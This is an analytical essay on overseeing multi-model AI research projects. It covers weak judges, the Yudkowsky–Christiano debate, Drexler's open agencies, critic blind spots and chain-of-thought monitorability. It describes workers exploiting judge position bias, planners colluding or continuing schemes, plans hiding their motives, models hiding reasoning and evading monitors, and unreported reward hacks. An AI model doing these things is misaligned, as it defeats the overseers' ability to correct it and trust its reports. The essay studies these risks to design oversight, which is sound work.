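Picking out the best of the 2^60 paths takes 60 bits. A judge as good as the researchers supplies 13.3 bits, which cuts the number of candidate paths by a factor of about 10,000. A judge as good as Fable 5 supplies 1.7 bits, which cuts it by a factor of about three. The weaker judge looks better in the last column, because it still gets six more decisions right than a coin toss would. The bits are a better guide to who is steering the project, but if each good decision helps a little regardless of the others, the last column is a better guide to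 how the project will turn out.

These figures use accuracy rates from a different field, measured on pairs that at least one researcher found easy to separate. Many forks in a real project would be harder to judge, and people might do little better than chance on them too. The result for Fable 5 also depends heavily on its true accuracy, which is uncertain. It conveys no information if that accuracy is 50 percent and about 7 bits if it is 70 percent.

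When the judge is weak, the workers who write the proposals gain control of the project only if they write them so that the judge errs in the direction they want. If they propose honestly, the judge's mistakes are random and the project wanders.

They would have some means of doing so. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. An effect of that size would give the favoured proposal a 62.5 percent chance of winning an otherwise even contest. At those odds, a worker that always put its favourite in the better position would win about 37 decisions out of 60. Its hidden preference would then shape the project about as strongly as a 60 percent judge's skill moves it towards the real goal. The scaffold can prevent this by showing the judge each pair in both orders. It is harder to stop a worker from wording its favourite as the perfect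 answer to tonight's question, a quality that the models overvalued. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is already very good at producing what an AI grader will like.

A worker that writes both proposals has a simpler option. It can make both serve its own purpose, and even a perfect judge could then only choose between them.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on one-day agents

In 2018, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the institute where Soares works, argued about whether agents of modest ability can keep control of something smarter than themselves. Christiano hoped to build a capable AI from many copies of a weaker, well-meaning one. Each copy would work briefly on a piece of a problem, a new model would learn to imitate the group as a whole, and the process would repeat with copies of the new model.

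Yudkowsky objected that good parts need not make a good whole. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's example of a man in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole might answer questions in fluent Chinese, but the man understands none of it. Yudkowsky added that the man therefore can't use the room to order the food he likes. An agent's good intentions likewise apply only to what the agent understands. If a large group of agents understands something that no member does, the members' good intentions don't apply to it.

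In an earlier discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano had described people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He asked how a series of agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus, if each agent started out knowing only arithmetic, was bright enough to grasp algebra by evening, and then stopped. He thought they could do it only by carrying out the steps of an intelligent program that none of them understood. Even if they were good people with permission to depart from the rules, they wouldn't know when to, because they couldn't tell whether the program's work would do good or harm. He doubted that one-day agents somewhat below average human intelligence would ever invent the wheel.

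Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is safe because its parts are. He thought misalignment came from particular optimisation pressures, such as when a process searches hard for whatever scores well and finds something harmful, rather than from combining parts in itself. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such a search, and repeat.

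He also conceded that his method could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, though he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even in short stretches. He agreed that well-meaning agents can together end up carrying out a harmful search, which would bring back the original problem. Yudkowsky was thinking specifically of a group that finds whatever makes its own members signal approval, and so learns to manipulate them. Christiano thought their real disagreement was about how far thinking can be divided into small pieces, and proposed testing this on simple tasks. MAKER later showed that the work of carrying out a known strategy can be divided very well, though the work of inventing one may not be.

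They also disagreed about where trustworthy agents would come from. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy. But he thought an AI would have to be very powerful, and therefore dangerous to build, to imitate even a person of modest intelligence that exactly. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, but he was content with imitators that "mess up all over the place", provided their mistakes didn't lead them to pursue something harmful.

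A trusted re-planner could be like that, often wrong but never scheming. Unlike the people in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, it sees the goal and the whole plan. But if its workers propose a chemical mechanism it can't follow, and it approves the proposal because the summary mentions battery life, it is acting without understanding, like the man in the room.

Christiano's defence does not cover this case either, because it requires that no part of the system does the dangerous kind of searching. The trusted re-planner may meet that condition, but the workers may not, since they are strong models trained hard to succeed. The re-planner is a trusted model because nobody fully trusts the workers. On his account, the project's safety depends mainly on how developers trained the workers, and a harmless re-planner can do little to make up for bad training.

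Yudkowsky argued that we can confirm a program solves a Rubik's Cube by running it, but that it is much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. A trusted re-planner would similarly struggle to tell whether a proposal that helps the battery also serves some other purpose. Christiano's solution was an overseer that is smarter than the agent it checks and has some insight into that agent's reasoning, but a weak re-planner would be checking models smarter than itself.

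## Can the role be split up so that no single component holds the goal?

A weak re-planner would have to check models smarter than itself. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed letting strong models check one another instead, with none of them in charge of the whole job. He developed the idea first for AI in general and later for language models.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls the first version Comprehensive AI Services. A service is an AI system that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. One service might translate a book. Another might build new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task without containing a single system that does everything.

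The workers in the battery project are already services. The re-planner fits that description less well, because its job lasts as long as the project. Drexler would make strategic planning a service that senior people consult. He accepts that competition will push people to hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence or fast trading, but argues that quality matters more than speed in strategy. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people lose little by making the choice themselves. If time is short, they can scan the options and choose quickly, or approve a strategy in advance that leaves room for surprises.

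By week six, the scientist was reading one paragraph and approving, which is uncomfortably close to making a quick gut choice from a list that a model wrote. The battery project also falls between his two cases. At ordinary speed she has all evening to decide, but if the workers run 20 times faster, she has 101 minutes between decisions.

Drexler argues that optimising advice for results gives an adviser reason to manipulate its client, whereas optimising it for results *given* the client's choice need not. In the battery project, developers could reward the adviser for accurately forecasting what each plan would lead to if the scientist chose it. The adviser would then gain little by pushing her towards any of them. (It might gain something, since only the chosen plan produces a result to score, and some results are easier to predict.)

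Drexler also took up an example from Soares, who had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that medical research is many jobs. Some people develop techniques and run experiments, while others allocate money, review rival proposals or regulate trials. He found it hard to imagine developers teaching one system to treat all this as a single task. That was reasonable in 2019, but Cursor's engineers have since divided up the work, much as Drexler expected, while making a single root planner responsible for everything in the user's instructions.

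### Agencies instead of agents

In 2023 Drexler adapted the idea to language models, under the name "open agency". Several models propose plans, independent critics compare them, people choose with the critics' help, and agents with bounded tasks carry out the chosen plan. He contrasts this with the single agent that most discussions of AI risk assume:

| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
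| Goals | Inside the agent, and by default they include seeking power | Prompts, which several models turn into different plans |
| Plans | Inside the agent, perhaps unreadable and in effect secret | Written proposals, which independent critics help to compare |
| Actions | The agent's own, perhaps against opposition | Small steps by several task-focused agents |
| Control | People face a powerful agent that may deceive them | Independent monitors check the results and guide changes to the plan |

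Drexler adds that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a model of any ability could fill any role. An open agency could use both the best available planner and the best available critic, which a project with a weak trusted re-planner can't do.

He claims, much as Christiano does, that a model that takes its goal from a prompt has no goal of its own to defend. But he was writing about models that mostly predicted text and, as he put it, were not agents that seek goals. Developers have since trained planners on outcomes, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, and such a planner may have aims besides the one in its prompt. The arrangement has to work even if it does, so the critics matter more than they did in 2023.

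### One decision, step by step

On day 45 of the battery project, two sets of results disagree. The scaffold sends the goal, the remaining budget and the plan record to three planning models from different developers, and each writes two plans. One plan is to repeat both experiments, and another is to cut open cells from each supplier to look for differences.

Three critics then read all six plans without being told which models wrote them. One checks the chemistry and another checks the cost. The third searches the complete log for results missing from the plans, and finds the note from day 10 about one supplier's swollen cells. The scientist reads the plans and the objections, and decides to cut open that supplier's cells first. The scaffold saves her decision and sends out ten tasks, each with a budget and a deadline.

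| Component | Its part in the decision | What it keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three planners | Propose two plans each | Nothing |
| Three critics | Object and compare | Nothing |
| Scientist | Chooses | Her memory of the project and her idea of what it is for |
| Scaffold | Passes text between the others | The code that starts the process again tomorrow |
| Plan record | Supplies the goal and the history | The goal, the choice, her reasons, the rejected plans and the objections |
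| Ten workers | Carry out one task each | Nothing once they hand in their results |

Only the scientist keeps the goal in mind overnight. If a seventh model made the choice instead, the goal would last only as a line of text, as in Anthropic's coding harness. Splitting the role can therefore remove the lasting goal from every model while leaving it in the system.

### A new planner every evening

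The planners in this example keep no memory, so the scaffold could use different ones each evening. Drexler recommends something similar to prevent collusion, or secret cooperation between AI systems against the people using them. He thinks collusion is easier when there are few systems, when they are alike, when a partial conspiracy is enough, when they meet repeatedly and can see what the others did, and when they all know that these conditions hold. He would reverse each condition, for example by using many different critics, any one of which could expose a bad plan. He would also use fixed models without memory, which treat every problem as their first.

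A planner that stops tonight can't keep a private intention until tomorrow or repay a critic for being lenient last week. Switching between models also limits each one's influence. If the scaffold picks one of four models at random every evening, each makes about 15 of the 60 decisions. If a model starts a scheme that needs five evenings in a row, the chance that it is picked for the other four is (1/4)^4, or one in 256.

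But research builds on earlier results. Tonight's planner needs the information about the swollen cells, so it reads the record, which also shows what earlier planners proposed, what the critics objected to and what the scientist approved. Decisions are again repeated and visible to everyone, one of the conditions that Drexler thought would help systems collude. A planner could also continue an earlier planner's unfinished scheme after reading the notes.

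Unintended drift is probably the more common problem. In Menon and colleagues' trading experiments, several models that inherited a drifting agent's transcript also drifted. One compromise would be to show planners the goal and the raw results but not the earlier plans, and have one critic read everything. Planners would then sometimes propose approaches that had already failed, and the critic would have to catch them.

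### What the parts can do together

A set of bounded services might not behave differently from one agent. In the comments under Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety, asked why nobody would connect some services and end up with the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. A planning service might work for only a short time, but if someone asked it for a plan to cure cancer, the plan could still involve deceiving people who might interfere. Someone in a hurry could also remove the part that makes plans readable and have the planner write directly for machines.

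Shah, an AI safety researcher, conceded the point about deceptive plans. He wrote that the dangerous subgoals are now "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He still thought this would be easier to deal with, because people can inspect a plan and can ask for something sensible instead of the best possible result. He admitted he couldn't fully explain why it would be easier.

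In the battery project, a planner that runs for half an hour gains nothing from a large reserve in week nine. But a good plan for reaching week twelve may include one, and may also delay telling the funders about a failed control. The workers will carry out both instructions. A short-lived planner therefore gives some protection against a model that pursues its own goals, but hardly any against one that writes a ruthless plan for the goal it was given.

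Organisations can also defend goals that none of their members cares about. Suppose that at decision 30 the funders change the goal line to faster charging. One critic still has instructions to reject plans that don't extend battery life. The scaffold keeps renewing bookings for the ageing tests, and planners see from the record that charging experiments tend to fail review. Each part is only doing its job, but together they make the project resist the change.

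A system of services will tend to preserve itself and gather resources, because services that break down or provide no value disappear. Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light. He argues that they don't amount to a will, any more than similar tendencies in an economy do. But he acknowledges that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and calls for research on how to avoid it.

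The distinction matters less to the funders, who want the project to change course and find that it won't. They have an advantage over anyone trying to reform a company, because they can search every prompt and scheduled task for the old goal and replace it. Drexler notes that security software protects a system's integrity while still letting authorised people upgrade or replace it, and a goal could work the same way. Some resistance to change is useful, since a worker's report shouldn't be able to change the project's goal.

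### Critics with the same blind spot

Suppose each of the three critics catches 70 percent of bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a bad plan 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³).

Now suppose they are copies of one model, and that a fifth of bad plans are of a kind this model never notices. To catch 70 percent overall, each copy must catch 87.5 percent of the rest. All three then miss

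0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

or about 20 percent of bad plans, and no number of extra copies can bring that below 20 percent. A planner built on the same model may also be especially likely to write plans of this kind, since it sees nothing wrong with them.

Models from different developers should share fewer blind spots, but they will still share some because they learn from much of the same text. People and simple measurements can help catch some of what the models miss. A critic with a different job, such as the one that searched the log for overlooked results, also helps.

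More critics also mean more false alarms. If three critics each wrongly object to 10 percent of good plans, and do so independently, at least one will object to about 27 percent of them. Unusual good plans would probably be flagged most often, and the project may need one when its results stop making sense. The scientist can overrule an objection, but she needs to understand it first.

### The price of dividing the job

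If the record is 50,000 tokens long, three planners and three critics together read 300,000 tokens each evening, compared with 50,000 for a single planner. Over sixty evenings, the totals are 18 million and 3 million tokens. The larger total would be affordable for a project with 600 worker tasks. Losing context may be a bigger problem. A planner that has worked on the project for weeks may remember that one test rig gives odd readings on humid days, even if nobody wrote it down.

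Shah doubted that divided systems would stay competitive. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a single piece had overtaken systems assembled from parts, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. He expected services to arrive first, but thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

Few studies directly compare divided planners with single ones, so the best evidence comes from engineers who tried several designs. Lin's designs at Cursor ended with one root planner in charge, and Anthropic gave its application builder a separate evaluator but left the planning to one model. This experience supports independent critics more clearly than several planners. However, these projects built software, where tests can settle many disputes, and nobody measured whether dividing the role made the system easier to redirect.

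A fair comparison would use the same models and the same total compute for both designs. Otherwise the agency might do better only because six models worked on each decision instead of one.

### Plans that people can read

Much of the case for agencies depends on plans being visible. Drexler points out that other components must be able to follow a plan, so it can't exist only as activity inside a network. With some caveats, people may be able to read it too, and he would treat a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection.

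He is right that people can see which tasks such a plan gives the workers, but they can't necessarily see why the planner chose them. The planner might write "Cut open supplier B's cells first" because that is the best way to explain the conflicting results, because it postpones a test that would reveal an earlier mistake, or because the planner tends to favour work with microscopes. The instruction would read the same in each case, and the planner could add a good scientific reason that played no part in its choice.

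A long series of plans gives better evidence of bias than a single plan. Suppose an honest planner would recommend microscope work half the time, a biased one would always recommend it, and the scientist starts with odds of 99 to 1 against bias. One recommendation of microscope work only doubles the odds of bias. Ten in a row multiply them by 2^10, or 1,024, which makes bias about ten times as likely as honesty. But someone has to think of counting these recommendations, and if four models take turns planning, collecting ten plans from each takes about 40 evenings.

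OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, was substantially more effective for oversight than looking only at actions and final outputs in almost every setting studied. A finished plan is a final output, so an agency that passes only finished plans to its critics withholds some of the best evidence about those plans.

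That evidence is getting weaker. In March, researchers reported in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) that models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on request. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expected monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. They studied how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can control what it does write. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. Some changes to a model's architecture improve its unwritten reasoning, and so does lower *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

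perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor. Still, as draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, points out, developers work hard to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress makes written reasoning less complete.

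The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its tests of models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

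The Chinese news outlet Phoenix reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about six minutes. The scientist spends 30 minutes on each decision, so a planner might soon weigh a whole evening's options without writing anything down, although choosing experiments is a different skill from competition mathematics.

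Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to do so when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this without instructions. Recent models also more often got past monitors that checked only their actions. Phoenix reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

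Punishing an agency's planners for what they reveal can also make them less open. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a small experiment from Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, in which training put pressure on the model's visible reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end, and signs of hacking in its solutions became more common. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Critics in the battery project could still read the planners' reasoning, but developers should be wary of using the critics' objections as a training reward.

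Using a smaller planner that reasons for longer might also help. OpenAI found that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it uses more computing. But three such planners might write 20,000 words each in an evening. At 250 words a minute, the scientist would need four hours to read them, so she would have to leave most of the reading to another model.
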